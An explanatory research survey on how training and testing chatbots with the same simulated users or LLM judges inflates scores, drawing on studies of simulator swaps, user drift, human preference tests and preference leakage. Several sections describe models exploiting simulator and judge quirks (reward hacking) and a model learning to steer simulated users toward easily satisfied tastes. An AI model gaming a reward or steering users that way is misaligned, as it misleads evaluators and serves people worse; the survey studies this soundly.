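In the example, the person gains less than they could but never ends up worse off. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains how a loss can follow when one feature reaches a limit and training continues to change another. Suppose practical detail cannot rise above 0.4. Training first raises both features to 0.4, giving a score of 0.8 for the simulator and 0.2 for the person. After that, it can only add references to the old profession. When these reach 0.9, the simulator's score has risen to 1.3 and the person's has fallen to −0.05, but a team watching only the simulator's score would see steady progress.

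### How often an imperfect simulator gets a ranking wrong

Unless s and h point in exactly the same direction, the simulator and the person will rank some pair of answers in opposite orders. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves a general version for policies, which are rules for how to act in every situation. If training can choose among all policies, two reward functions avoid such conflicts only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score.

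A simulated user can also be wrong about what happens next in a conversation. For example, it may patiently answer a clumsy question when a real user would leave. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the theorem to these errors and finds them harder to rule out. With finitely many policies, an imperfect but conflict-free reward function exists under mild conditions, but the researchers found no matching guarantee for imperfect predictions.

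The theorems prove that a reversed pair exists, but not that the two methods in a particular study are such a pair. An imperfect simulator may well rank most methods correctly. The risk of a reversal is higher in a circular study because training pushes the model toward answers that the simulator overrates.

### Size, ranking and individual fit

People use simulated scores to support claims about how much a model improves on an ordinary one, which of several methods is best, or how well the model suits each individual. These claims depend on the quirk term in different ways.

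A simulator can measure the size of a gain accurately only if the contribution of its quirks is close to zero, or at least known. If a personalized model scores 20 points more than an ordinary one and quirks account for 15 of them, real users gain 5. A simulator can still rank models correctly as long as its quirks don't reverse the order. *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access* (Bernard and Balog, 2024) gives an example with two assistants that succeed with real users 10% and 20% of the time. One simulator estimates 5% and 80%, and another estimates 15% and 25%. Both rank the assistants correctly, but the first estimates a gap of 75 points instead of 10.

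A simulator can get the average right and still be wrong about every individual. Suppose half of all retired nurses enjoy references to their work and half dislike them, and a simulator reproduces these proportions but gives each nurse the opposite taste. A model that learns perfectly from this simulator will annoy every nurse, yet it will get the highest possible score when tested on the same simulator.

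Researchers can test whether a model adapts to individual users by giving Ruth, a simulated user, the answers it wrote for another user. If her score doesn't fall, the model's gain came from changes that raise scores for all the simulated users. If it does fall, the model has adapted to the simulator's version of Ruth, which may or may not resemble a real person with her profile.

### What simulators for training and testing must get right

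Bernard and Balog argue that the two uses call for different qualities. A simulator for training should behave as real users do, so that the assistant learns how to respond to them. A simulator for testing should predict how well an assistant A performs with real users U. In their notation, the simulated users U* are good enough if

$$|M(A, U) - M(A, U^*)| \le \varepsilon$$

where M is a measure of performance, such as the share of conversations that achieve the user's goal, and ε is the largest acceptable error.

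They tested whether the simulators that imitate users most closely also predict the assistant's success most accurately, using five sets of conversations on subjects such as restaurants and bus timetables. For each set, they ranked four simulators on both abilities. With two measures of imitation, this gave ten comparisons, six of which showed a negative correlation between the rankings. This is weak evidence, since each ranking had only four entries, the simulators were simple tables of probabilities, and the researchers judged success with a formula they wrote themselves. But there is no reason to expect the two abilities to go together, because a simulator could imitate Ruth's hesitant questions perfectly and still misjudge which answers she would find helpful.

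Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that average accuracy is the wrong standard for a training simulator. A simulator can be 99% accurate and still fail in one situation that training learns to bring about repeatedly. They propose choosing the simulator that does best against the policy that exposes its largest error:

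$$\min_{\hat{M}} \max_{\pi} \left| V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat{M}) \right|$$

V is the value of policy π, M is the real world, and M̂ is the simulator. An algorithm searches for policies whose value the simulator gets wrong, then corrects the simulator with real data on those policies. For simulated users, this would mean repeatedly showing real people the kinds of answers the model has learned to give in training. Dann and colleagues tested the approach on control tasks, where collecting such data is much easier.

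Their standard is also less demanding than perfect realism, because it excludes details that don't affect the policy's value. A simulated Ruth doesn't need to make the real Ruth's typing errors if they don't affect which answers suit her.

A simulator with a large error can still be useful for testing if the error is predictable. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) discusses a method for predicting real-world performance that runs some trials both in simulation and in reality, then uses the difference to correct the other simulated results. The method works best if the difference is the same every time. For example, if a simulator overrated every assistant by 10 points, a modest number of paired trials would reveal the error. Circular training undermines this approach if researchers measure the error on ordinary models and apply it to a model trained on the simulator,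 because the simulator's error is probably larger for that model.

### When circularity is harmless

Some questions concern only the simulator, such as whether a method can learn a fixed set of preferences from 10 examples instead of 100, or whether its code works. For these questions, the simulator's preferences are the correct answers by definition. Cao and colleagues describe their simulated test as a controlled approximation and leave trials with real users to future work. A bad result is also informative, because a method that fails to learn from its own simulator is unlikely to do better with people, whose choices are less consistent.

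Circularity also does no harm if training cannot change the features on which the simulator and people disagree. In the two-feature example, a model that could change only the amount of practical detail would get the same score from both. But researchers usually need evidence from people to know whether this condition holds.

### What another simulator can reveal

A cross-simulator test can detect some quirks but not others. Let C(m) be the contribution of quirks that all simulators share, and P₁(m) and P₂(m) the contributions of quirks private to simulators 1 and 2. The two scores are

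$$S_1(m) = H(m) + C(m) + P_1(m), \qquad S_2(m) = H(m) + C(m) + P_2(m)$$

and the difference between them is P₁(m) − P₂(m). The shared quirks cancel out, and so does the person's score.

Suppose that answers have three features: practical detail, references to the user's profession, and bulleted lists. The person cares only about detail, with weights (1, 0, 0). Simulator 1 rewards all three equally, with weights (1, 1, 1), and simulator 2 rewards the first two, with weights (1, 1, 0). A model trained for simulator 1, again with a change of length 1, scores 1.73 on simulator 1, 1.15 on simulator 2 and 0.58 with the person. Switching to simulator 2 reveals the model's reliance on bulleted lists, but not that half of the remaining score comes from references to the user's profession.

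A large drop therefore means the model has probably learned a quirk of the first simulator, although the second simulator's quirks could also cause the drop. A small drop is only weak evidence that people would like the model.

How weak it is depends on how many errors language models have in common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated this using nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer was wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The number of effectively independent votes in a panel of k judges is

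$$n_{eff} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\varphi}}$$

where φ̄ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine gave the wrong answer to 51 of the 1,000 questions, where independent judges would have done so less than once.

These were questions about meaning, and people disagreed about many of them. Kohli also found about two effective votes when models chose the better of two answers, a task closer to what simulated users do. If simulators share errors to the same degree, a model that does well on five of them has passed far fewer than five independent tests.

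### Related faults

Dietz and colleagues list 13 ways evaluation by language models can go wrong. Several inflate scores, as circularity does, but different checks expose them.

| Fault | What happens | Would new questions with the same judge expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Test-set leakage | The model saw the test questions or answers during training | Yes |
| Ordinary overfitting | The model learned accidental features of its particular training examples | Yes |
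| Reward over-optimization | Training pushed the reward up until real quality began to suffer | No, if the judge rewards the same things |
| A judge's liking for its own text | The judge favors writing that resembles its own output | No |
| Circularity | The training labels and the test verdicts have the same source | No |

Most teams hold some questions out of training, and a careful team can use them to rule out leakage and overfitting. In a circular study, the same simulator also labels the held-out questions. The model does well on them because it has learned the simulator's general preferences, so its high score partly reflects how well it has learned the simulator's errors.

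Over-optimization is a fault in the model, while circularity is a fault in the test, so either can occur without the other. A model that serves people well can get a high score on a circular test, and an over-optimized model can be given a sound test in which people notice the problem.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that a good definition of reward hacking, a broader term for such failures, should say which stand-in rewards are reasonable and how low the true reward must fall. In the two-feature example, the person gained 0.35 from the model trained for the simulator. If the threshold is the person's score before training, no reward hacking took place, but the circular test still overstated the gain by a factor of four.

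A judge can favor its own text even if it played no part in the training. GPT-4 might rate an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4 above one built on Llama just because the writing is familiar. A different problem arises if a small Llama model is trained on GPT-4's choices between other models' answers. It could learn to mention Ruth's nursing career, and GPT-4 would reward this even if the prose sounded nothing like its own. Comparing models from several families helps to detect a bias toward familiar text, but detecting the bias toward mentions of nursing requires a judge that doesn't share it.

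### The answer key as a ceiling

Soboroff (2024) raises a different objection in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. He works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which runs long-standing competitions for search engines. Assessors decide which documents are relevant to each query, and the search engines score points for ranking those documents first.

Soboroff's argument starts from the fact that the answer key would get a perfect score if someone entered it in the competition, so no system can score higher. A new system that finds a relevant document the key lists as irrelevant loses points, even though it is right. If a language model wrote the key, a better model will therefore appear worse wherever it disagrees with the older one. And if that language model is also part of the systems under test, Soboroff writes, the researchers are "stuck in a loop".

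An experiment that he and two colleagues published in 2001 shows how this can happen. They replaced the human answer key with documents drawn at random from those that the competing systems had found. The best systems then ranked near the bottom. Good documents that many systems had found were more likely to be in the random key. The test therefore rewarded systems for resembling the others and penalized the best ones for finding what the others had missed.

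Soboroff accepts that answer keys made by people also impose a ceiling, and says that apparently superhuman scores on such tests are just measurement error. But he argues that human judgment, unlike an existing model's, is a sensible ideal for a system that serves humans. The argument is even stronger for personalization, where the system is trying to satisfy the user's own preference.

Another reply is that a judge may know more than the systems it tests. Soboroff accepts that this is possible, for example if developers have trained the judge on human judgments of the same queries. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) add that the judge might be too expensive to use as a search engine, so it would remain separate from the systems it tests. But they object that if people have to supply the extra information, the evaluation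 still needs people, and if a program can collect it, the system under test can too.

The argument also applies less directly to personalized models, because most tests of them have no answer key. A judge compares two new answers, and it may recognize a good answer that it could not have written. Its writing ability then doesn't limit the score, but its preferences still do, because the answer it most prefers gets the top score. In the two-feature example, the best possible model for the person scored 0.45 with a simulator whose maximum was 1.41. This limit matters less for weak models, which can improve a lot before they reach the point where the judge and the user disagree.

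### Simulated users who change during the test

So far, Ruth has been the same person whichever model she talks to. But in *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) show that a simulated user can change depending on the assistant, which they call user drift. A persona leaves most of a person's life unspecified, and the language model playing the user fills in the rest from whatever it reads, including the assistant's replies. In their example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to two health coaches. One coach uses technical language, and the simulator may start to answer as a serious athlete. The other speaks in general terms, and the simulator may answer as someone less active. If the less active man is more satisfied, his coach may be better, or he may just be easier to please.

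Experiments with real people avoid the problem because a person's background is settled before the experiment begins. If researchers assign people to coaches at random, each coach gets a similar mix of athletes and non-athletes. Giving two simulated users the same description controls only for the traits that the description mentions.

The effect on a comparison can be written as

$$\tau_{true} = \tau_{observed} - \delta$$

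where τ is the difference in satisfaction between two assistants and δ is the part due to the change in users. Suppose simulated users give a personalized assistant 8 out of 10 and an ordinary one 5, an observed difference of 3. The users who emerge in conversation with the personalized assistant would have given the ordinary one 7. Those who emerge with the ordinary assistant would have given the personalized one 6. For either group, the personalized assistant is better by only 1 point. The other 2 points are drift.

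To detect drift, Lin and colleagues asked simulated users about things that no conversation with a chatbot should change. In a movie recommendation experiment, an assistant praised a movie in one condition and criticized it in the other. The researchers then asked the simulated users about their race, citizenship and politics. They ran 100 personas 30 times each with most models, and the answers often differed between the conditions. A survey experiment, in which simulated users read one of two political statements, gave similar results.

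Drift may not disappear as models improve, because it comes from their skill at inferring a coherent person from limited evidence. Two of the weaker models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 4B, drifted very little in the movie experiment, but Gemma 3 4B drifted the most in the survey.

Adding detail to the personas often reduced drift. Answers to questions closely related to the topic usually helped, but region, income, education and marital status sometimes made drift worse. Many persona datasets consist largely of general demographic facts, which may not be enough to keep a simulated user stable.

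For personalized models, drift could favor the model under test. If an assistant assumes that Ruth likes quiet gardens and recommends several, the simulator may start playing a Ruth who likes them. The assistant's guess then looks correct because it helped create the preference. Training on such conversations could teach a model to steer simulated users toward tastes that are easy to satisfy. The risk is greatest when the simulator talks to each assistant separately, because each conversation can produce a different Ruth. A judge that reads both answers side by side uses a single version of her, although the answers can still influence that version.

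## Experiments that change the simulated user between training and testing

In the early 2000s, well before language models could play users, engineers trained telephone booking systems on simulated callers and usually tested each system on the same simulated caller. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues (2005) compared this practice to testing on the training data, and measured what happened when a system was tested on a different simulated caller.

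### Three simulated callers booking a flight

The booking system had to collect the origin, destination, date and time of the caller's trip. Each of these four facts could be unknown, known or confirmed, so a conversation could be in any of 3⁴ = 81 states. At each turn the system could ask for a fact, confirm it with a direct question ("Did you say London?") or confirm it in passing ("A flight to London"), and it could do this for several facts at once. A learning algorithm tried these moves over 100,000 training cycles and estimated how much reward each one led to in each state. A completed booking earned 20 points, and each system turn subtracted 1.

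The researchers fitted three statistical models of a caller to the same 697 recorded conversations between 97 people and four handcrafted booking systems. The models produced abstract moves such as "gives destination, London" instead of sentences. The bigram model, the simplest, chose a reply according to how often it had followed the system's last move in the recordings. The Levin model allowed only replies that fit the question, such as a date when the system asked for one, but these could also include extra information. The Pietquin model added a goal, a memory and a level of satisfaction.

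In the test, the system scored 25 points for each fact it obtained and another 25 for each fact it confirmed, and lost 1 point for every turn. A quick, complete booking therefore scored a little under 200. The policy trained on the bigram model averaged 129.9 with the bigram caller and 62.9 with the Pietquin caller. The best handcrafted system had averaged 108.2 in its recorded conversations.

The cause was a behavior that worked only with the bigram caller. In many states the policy confirmed facts in passing without asking a question. People in the recordings had often replied to turns that contained such a confirmation, so the bigram caller replied even when the turn contained nothing else. The other two callers usually stayed silent if the system had the fact right. The policy then went turn after turn without an answer, losing a point each time.

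All three policies scored about the same with the bigram caller, so it was also useless for comparing them. Schatzmann and colleagues concluded that their results raised "serious doubts" about learning and evaluating a policy with the same user model. They were more hopeful about good simulators, since the policies trained on the Levin and Pietquin models still did well with the bigram caller.

"Good" here meant more elaborate, as no people tried the trained policies. All three user models would also answer any number of questions at once, a fault that swapping one for another could not expose. Every trained policy opened by asking for all four facts together. On average, the policies requested more than 90% of the unknown facts in each state, compared with 24% to 43% for the handcrafted systems. Real callers might well have hung up, and the speech recognition of the time would have struggled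 with their answers.

The researchers also checked whether the recorded conversations scored higher when the handcrafted system had behaved more like a trained policy. The correlations were 0.28 for the Pietquin policy, 0.21 for Levin and 0.16 for bigram. This agrees with the results of the swap, but none of the handcrafted systems had used a strategy like those of the trained policies, so the recordings contain little evidence about the trained policies' most extreme behavior.

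### When a drop only means a harder user

Lemon and Liu (2007), in *Dialogue Policy Learning for combinations of Noise and User Simulation*, changed the simulated user's behaviour rather than the modelling technique. Their cooperative user replied the way callers did in a set of recordings, while their uncooperative user chose at random among all possible moves, including silence. They also varied the rate of speech recognition errors.

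A policy trained with cooperative users and little mishearing averaged 73.66 in those conditions, but only 9.99 with uncooperative users and frequent mishearing. Almost all of the drop came from the difficulty of the test, since the policy trained for exactly those difficult conditions scored only 10.22 in them. To tell whether a model has learned a quirk of its training simulator, researchers need to compare it with other models on the same test simulator, ideally including one trained on it.

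Lemon and Liu's main finding was that training with frequent mishearing worked at least as well as training with little, even for use in quiet conditions. They also write that policies trained on uncooperative users did well with cooperative ones, but that the reverse was not true. Their figures don't support this. With cooperative users and little mishearing, policies trained on uncooperative users scored about 55, while those trained on cooperative users scored about 74. The loss was smaller when policies trained on cooperative users were tested on uncooperative ones (about 26, against 38 for policies trained on uncooperative users). A difficult simulator is not necessarily a good one to train on, especially if it is difficult because it behaves at random.

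### A swap checked against people

Shi, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems*, added the comparison with people that the earlier studies lacked. They built six simulated users who wanted to find a restaurant or book a table. Three followed handwritten rules, and three had learned their behavior from recorded conversations. They trained one system on each simulator, tested every system on all six, and had about 100 people use each system and say whether it had solved their problem. In the table, a partly solved problem counts as half, and the averages over the five simulators a system was not trained on are calculated from the published success rates.

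| System trained on | Success on its own simulator | Average success on the other five | Problems solved, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, wording from templates | 98.3% | 78.9% | 81.4% |
| Rules, wording retrieved from real users | 92.5% | 94.3% | 90.6% |
| Rules, generated wording | 98.0% | 86.8% | 90.4% |
| Learned behavior, wording from templates | 97.8% | 54.1% | 78.1% |
| Learned behavior, retrieved wording | 96.5% | 50.0% | 82.3% |
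| Learned behavior and wording | 79.8% | 39.9% | 60.7% |

A system's success on its own simulator was a poor predictor of its rank with people. The system that people liked best came fifth of six by that measure, and the rank correlation was only 0.14. Average success on the other five simulators predicted the human ranking much better, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Both correlations are rough, because there are only six systems and the human figures have margins of error of 5 to 7 points.

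However, testing with unfamiliar simulators can exaggerate a failure as well as miss one. The three systems trained on learned behavior succeeded 40% to 54% of the time with unfamiliar simulators but solved 61% to 82% of people's problems.

### One assistant trained with four simulators

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran a similar experiment with language models. They started each time from the same small chatbot, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and changed only the simulator it trained with. All four simulators used a larger model from the same family, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct:

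- The basic role-player had instructions to act as a human user with a given goal, to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes. Suh and colleagues describe this as the most widely used approach.
- The role-player with a real opening took its first message from a real conversation and made up the rest.
- The role-player with personas also started from a real message, then followed a description chosen at random. It might be impatient, type carelessly, or ask for things that the assistant couldn't do.
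- The fine-tuned simulator had learned to predict the user's next message in about 269,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with OpenAI's models. It also started from a real message.

Each training conversation had up to five user messages. Two other language models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral Small 3.1, then scored the conversation from 0 to 10. They could see the user's goal, which the assistant could not, and considered whether the replies were clear, were useful and addressed that goal. Reinforcement learning made replies from higher-scoring conversations more likely. Each assistant trained on roughly 100,000 conversations.

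The simulators in this study therefore wrote the messages that determined which situations the assistant had to handle, but they did not evaluate it. The two judges determined what counted as handling those situations well.

For the cross-simulator test, the researchers paired each assistant with each simulator. They added a second fine-tuned simulator, which had learned from later WildChat conversations and had not been used to train the assistants. The table gives the average scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, with margins of error of at most 0.4 points. "Untrained" means the original chatbot.

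| Test simulator | Untrained | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with real opening | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

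Scores are comparable only within a row, because some simulators are easier to assist than others. In the top row, training with the basic role-player raised the score from 68.5 to 88.5. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 on the same role-player, which it had not encountered in training. A team that tested only on the basic role-player would conclude that the two assistants were equally good, but their scores differed by almost 10 points on the fine-tuned simulator. Tests with the bigram caller had similarly failed to distinguish between the booking policies.

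The gap also depended on the length of the conversation. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the one trained with the role-player given real openings. When that role-player played the user in testing, the gap stayed about the same from turn to turn. When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, both assistants did worse in later turns, and the one trained with the role-player declined much faster. It had trained mostly on orderly, cooperative follow-up messages.

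### WildBench and the size of the simulator

Suh and colleagues also tested the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 tasks from real WildChat conversations. The assistant reads a conversation up to the user's last message and writes the next reply. Three new judges (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) then check the reply against about 11 requirements specific to that task, and the researchers take the majority verdict.

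The untrained assistant met 51.1% of the requirements. Training raised this to 53.6% with the basic role-player, 56.6% with real openings, 57.7% with personas and 61.5% with the fine-tuned simulator. The order was the same for an assistant half the size. Making the role-player more realistic helped, but the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator still beat the one trained with personas in 58.5% of comparisons.

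The choice of simulator mattered most in open-ended work. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met more of the requirements than the one trained with the basic role-player, by 12.9 percentage points in creative writing and 10.2 in editing. In mathematics and coding, the difference was not statistically significant. Suh and colleagues suggest that these two tasks depend mainly on finding a correct answer, which practice with users doesn't teach.

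WildBench may somewhat favor the fine-tuned simulator because the benchmark's tasks and the simulator's training data come from the same population of WildChat users, although the researchers kept the conversations separate. Because those users are real, this overlap is a much weaker source of circularity than using the same simulator for training and testing.

Larger role-players brought little benefit. Assistants trained with Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B playing the personas met 57.5% and 59.2% of the requirements, compared with 57.7% for the original role-player. Larger fine-tuned simulators helped more, with assistants meeting 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements when trained with simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. According to the researchers, a stronger chatbot writes more fluently without becoming more like a typical user, while a larger fine-tuned model captures more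 of how people actually write. All these simulators are small by current standards, so it is unclear how well the best models of late 2026 would do as training partners.

Another comparison trained the assistant without a simulator. The assistant wrote a single reply to the beginning of each real WildChat conversation, and the same training judges scored it. This assistant met 61.0% of WildBench's requirements, nearly as many as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and more than any trained with a role-player. WildBench suits this method because both use a fixed history and one reply. Even so, a team that already has real conversations might do better to train on them directly than to use a role-player.

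### What 283 people preferred

The researchers then recruited 283 people through Prolific and randomly assigned each participant to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. The participant picked a topic from a list and worked on it with two unnamed assistants for at least five turns. Both assistants answered every message side by side. The participant chose the better answer, explained the choice, and continued the conversation from there. The study compared three assistants: the untrained one, the one trained with the basic role-player, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. At least 90 people compared each pair.

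| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic role-player vs. untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Fine-tuned simulator vs. untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Fine-tuned simulator vs. basic role-player | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

The assistant trained with the basic role-player gained 20 points when tested on that same simulator, but it was no more popular with people than the chatbot it started from. Participants who preferred it mentioned thoroughness and polish, while others often found it stiff and overly reliant on bullet points. Participants described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and attentive to context, although it lost some comparisons because its responses were too long or too literary.

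Both assistants answered within the same conversation, so neither could shape a whole conversation by itself. The study may therefore miss some effects of training on long exchanges.

### Why the gain survived the swap but not the people

The cross-simulator test only partly predicted this result. On the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained with the basic role-player had fallen relative to its rivals, but it still scored 12 points more than the untrained chatbot (72.9 against 60.9). Its gain over the chatbot was also 12 points on the second fine-tuned simulator. A researcher relying on those figures would have expected people to notice an improvement.

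One way to compare the tests is to divide this assistant's gain by the gain of the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator. For the human study, the gain is the win rate minus 50 percentage points.

| Test | Simulator or user | Judges | Share of the other assistant's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-simulator | Basic role-player | Apparently the training judges | 99% |
| Cross-simulator | Fine-tuned simulator | Apparently the training judges | 56% |
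| WildBench | Real messages, one reply | Three new models | 24% |
| Human study | Real people | The same people | 7% |

The share falls as the test conditions differ more from the training conditions. The percentages are only a rough guide because the scales differ. The last percentage is especially uncertain because, given the margin of error in the human study, the true share could be below zero or a little over half.

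One likely reason the cross-simulator test looked so favorable is that the two models that rewarded the assistants during training apparently also scored them in the test. Suh and colleagues report the test's results as rewards on the 0-to-10 scale used in training, and they specify different judges only for WildBench. They make a general remark in an appendix that they used separate judges for training and testing, but the details fit only WildBench.

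Let Q_u(m) be the points that assistant m gains from the quirks of simulator u, and Q_j(m) the points it gains from the quirks of judge j. The score is

$$S_{u,j}(m) = H(m) + Q_u(m) + Q_j(m)$$

Replacing simulator u while keeping the same judge leaves Q_j(m) unchanged. This term cancels in the difference between the two scores, as do quirks that the simulators share, so testing on even a perfect set of simulators would not reveal it. Swapping simulators can reveal only quirks specific to one of them, such as the basic role-player's unusually orderly follow-up messages.

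This would also explain why the test ranked the trained assistants correctly but exaggerated their progress. All of them trained with the same two judges and had the same opportunity to learn what those judges scored highly. If each gained about the same number of points from this, the gains cancel when the trained assistants are compared with each other, but not when they are compared with the untrained chatbot. The judges' instructions reserved the top score for thorough answers, and thoroughness was among the qualities some participants noticed in the assistant trained with the role-player.

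Other explanations are possible. The fine-tuned simulator may share quirks with the role-players, since both came from the same Qwen model. The human study also covered only writing, while the simulated conversations covered everything people ask about in WildChat. Rescoring the same simulated conversations with new judges would show how much the judges contributed. Suh and colleagues have released the conversations and the trained models, so another team could do this without recruiting participants.

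### Fine-tuning simulators on human messages

Suh and colleagues' results make a good case for training simulators on real users. Role-playing simulators almost never ended a conversation, while the fine-tuned simulator usually stopped when the real person had. Its spelling mistakes, punctuation and message length were also closer to those of real people.

Building a simulator from human data does not guarantee that it will train systems well, though. In the restaurant study by Shi and colleagues, systems trained on learned simulators did worse with people, on the whole, than those trained on simulators with handwritten rules. The learned simulators followed the most common paths in the recorded conversations and rarely asked whether there were other options. The handwritten rules included that question, so systems trained on them had practice in answering it. The study used only 1,310 conversations,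 but rare requests can be missing from a large collection too.

A fine-tuned simulator may also become less accurate as the assistant is trained. The simulator has learned how people respond to the assistants in its data, which were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for Suh and colleagues. As the new assistant changes, its replies become unlike any in that data, and it may learn to exploit the simulator's errors in responding to them, the risk that Dann and colleagues describe. Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations from later points in real ones and continuing them for only a few turns, or periodically collecting new conversations with people and retraining the simulator.

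In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) partly repeated the experiment by Suh and colleagues and found a much smaller benefit from fine-tuning the simulator. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen assistant with simulators built on Google's Gemma 3 4B. The assistant met 28.8% of WildBench's requirements before training, 39.8% after training with a role-player and 40.6% after training with a fine-tuned simulator. The two simulators therefore differed by 0.8 points. For an assistant of the same size, Suh and colleagues had found a difference of about 5 points between the fine-tuned simulator and the comparable role-player, which had a real opening. Naous and colleagues used smaller simulators, another judge and a score for every turn, and any of these could explain the smaller difference. They did not test the assistants with people.

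They proposed their own simulator, which privately rates each reply before writing the next message, so that it can replace the separate judge in training. On 909 conversations that people had rated, the 4-billion-parameter version's ratings correlated at 0.38 with people's, against 0.24 for a role-player of the same size. An assistant trained on these ratings met 41.4% of WildBench's requirements, a lead of less than one point over ordinary fine-tuning. But Gemini 3.1 Pro both judged this test and wrote the ratings from which the simulator learned, and that overlap could account for the lead.

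In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent experiment that changes the simulated user between training and testing. They trained a simulator on human conversations and on people's own accounts of what they had been thinking, then had it practice 13 difficult behaviors, such as withholding information or changing the requirements. Agents trained with this simulator averaged 29.5 points across eight sets of tasks, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. They scored higher with each of the nine simulators used for testing, including GPT-5.6, a close relative of GPT-5.5. Neither group had trained with any of the nine.

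Agreement among nine simulators is weaker evidence if they err in the same direction, and Phan and colleagues' own data show that some do. They had a fixed agent handle customer-service requests from τ-bench, a benchmark set in an airline and an online shop. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when three leading commercial models played the customers. Because the three models gave nearly identical results, swapping one for another would have suggested that the measurement was reliable, even though all three results were about 20 points too high. No people tested the agents trained with the new simulator, so it is unknown how much of the 3.4-point advantage people would notice.

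Studies also disagree about how realistic fine-tuned simulators are outside ordinary chat. In Phan and colleagues' test, every specialized simulator came within 10.3 points of the human success rate, while every off-the-shelf model missed it by at least 14.9. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* used the same benchmark with earlier models and found no such advantage. On its overall measure of likeness to people, four specialized simulators scored between 46.9 and 67.2 out of 100, while the best off-the-shelf model scored 76.0. One of the four, UserLM-8B, was trained on WildChat and scored 62.0. People who chat with a bot about an essay behave differently from customers with a detailed complaint, so a simulator trained only on such chats may not follow a long description of a customer and their complaint. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*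 (2026) therefore starts with fine-tuning and adds reinforcement learning that rewards both staying on task and writing naturally.

The assistants and agents in all these experiments learned to be generally helpful or to complete tasks, not to suit one person's taste. Even the personas in Suh and colleagues' study varied how users behaved, not which answers they liked. Conversation logs such as WildChat record what people wrote, but not which of two answers they would have chosen. A simulator fine-tuned on these logs could learn to write like Ruth, the retired nurse, and still misrepresent what she wants from a holiday. Correcting that would require data on choices made by people like her, and preferably on some of her own.

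## Experiments on related data generators and judges

When Suh and colleagues changed the simulated user, part of the inflated gain remained, probably because the judges had stayed the same. Other researchers have varied the judge instead. They train a model on one language model's output, then compare the scores it gets from judges that are more or less closely related to that language model. If the trained model's score falls as the judges become less closely related, some of its original score probably came from that relation.

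### Measuring preference leakage

Li and colleagues ran the most systematic experiments, which study preference leakage. In their setup, one language model generates training data, a smaller student model learns from it, and a judge scores the student. Leakage occurs when a judge related to the generator scores the student higher than an equally capable, unrelated judge would, because the student has learned a style, format or wording that the related judge rates highly. The generator and judge are related if they are the same model, if one derives from the other, or if they belong to the same model family.

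In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained separate copies of two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They used the base versions of both models, which had not yet learned from other chatbots' output how to follow instructions. GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama then judged the trained copies against each other on the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0 question sets.

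Let W(i, j) be the share of comparisons that the student of model i wins when model j is the judge. The preference leakage score for models i and j is

$$PLS(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{W(i,i) - A(i,j)}{A(i,j)} + \frac{W(j,j) - A(j,i)}{A(j,i)}\right], \qquad A(i,j) = \frac{W(i,i) + W(i,j)}{2}$$

A(i, j) is the average of the two judges' verdicts on student i, so the score measures how far each judge rates its own student above that average. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o's student beat Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons when GPT-4o judged, but in only 36.8% when Gemini judged. The average is 45.95%, and 55.1% is 19.9% higher. Gemini's verdict on its own student is 16.9% above that student's average. The leakage score is the mean of these two percentages, 18.4%.

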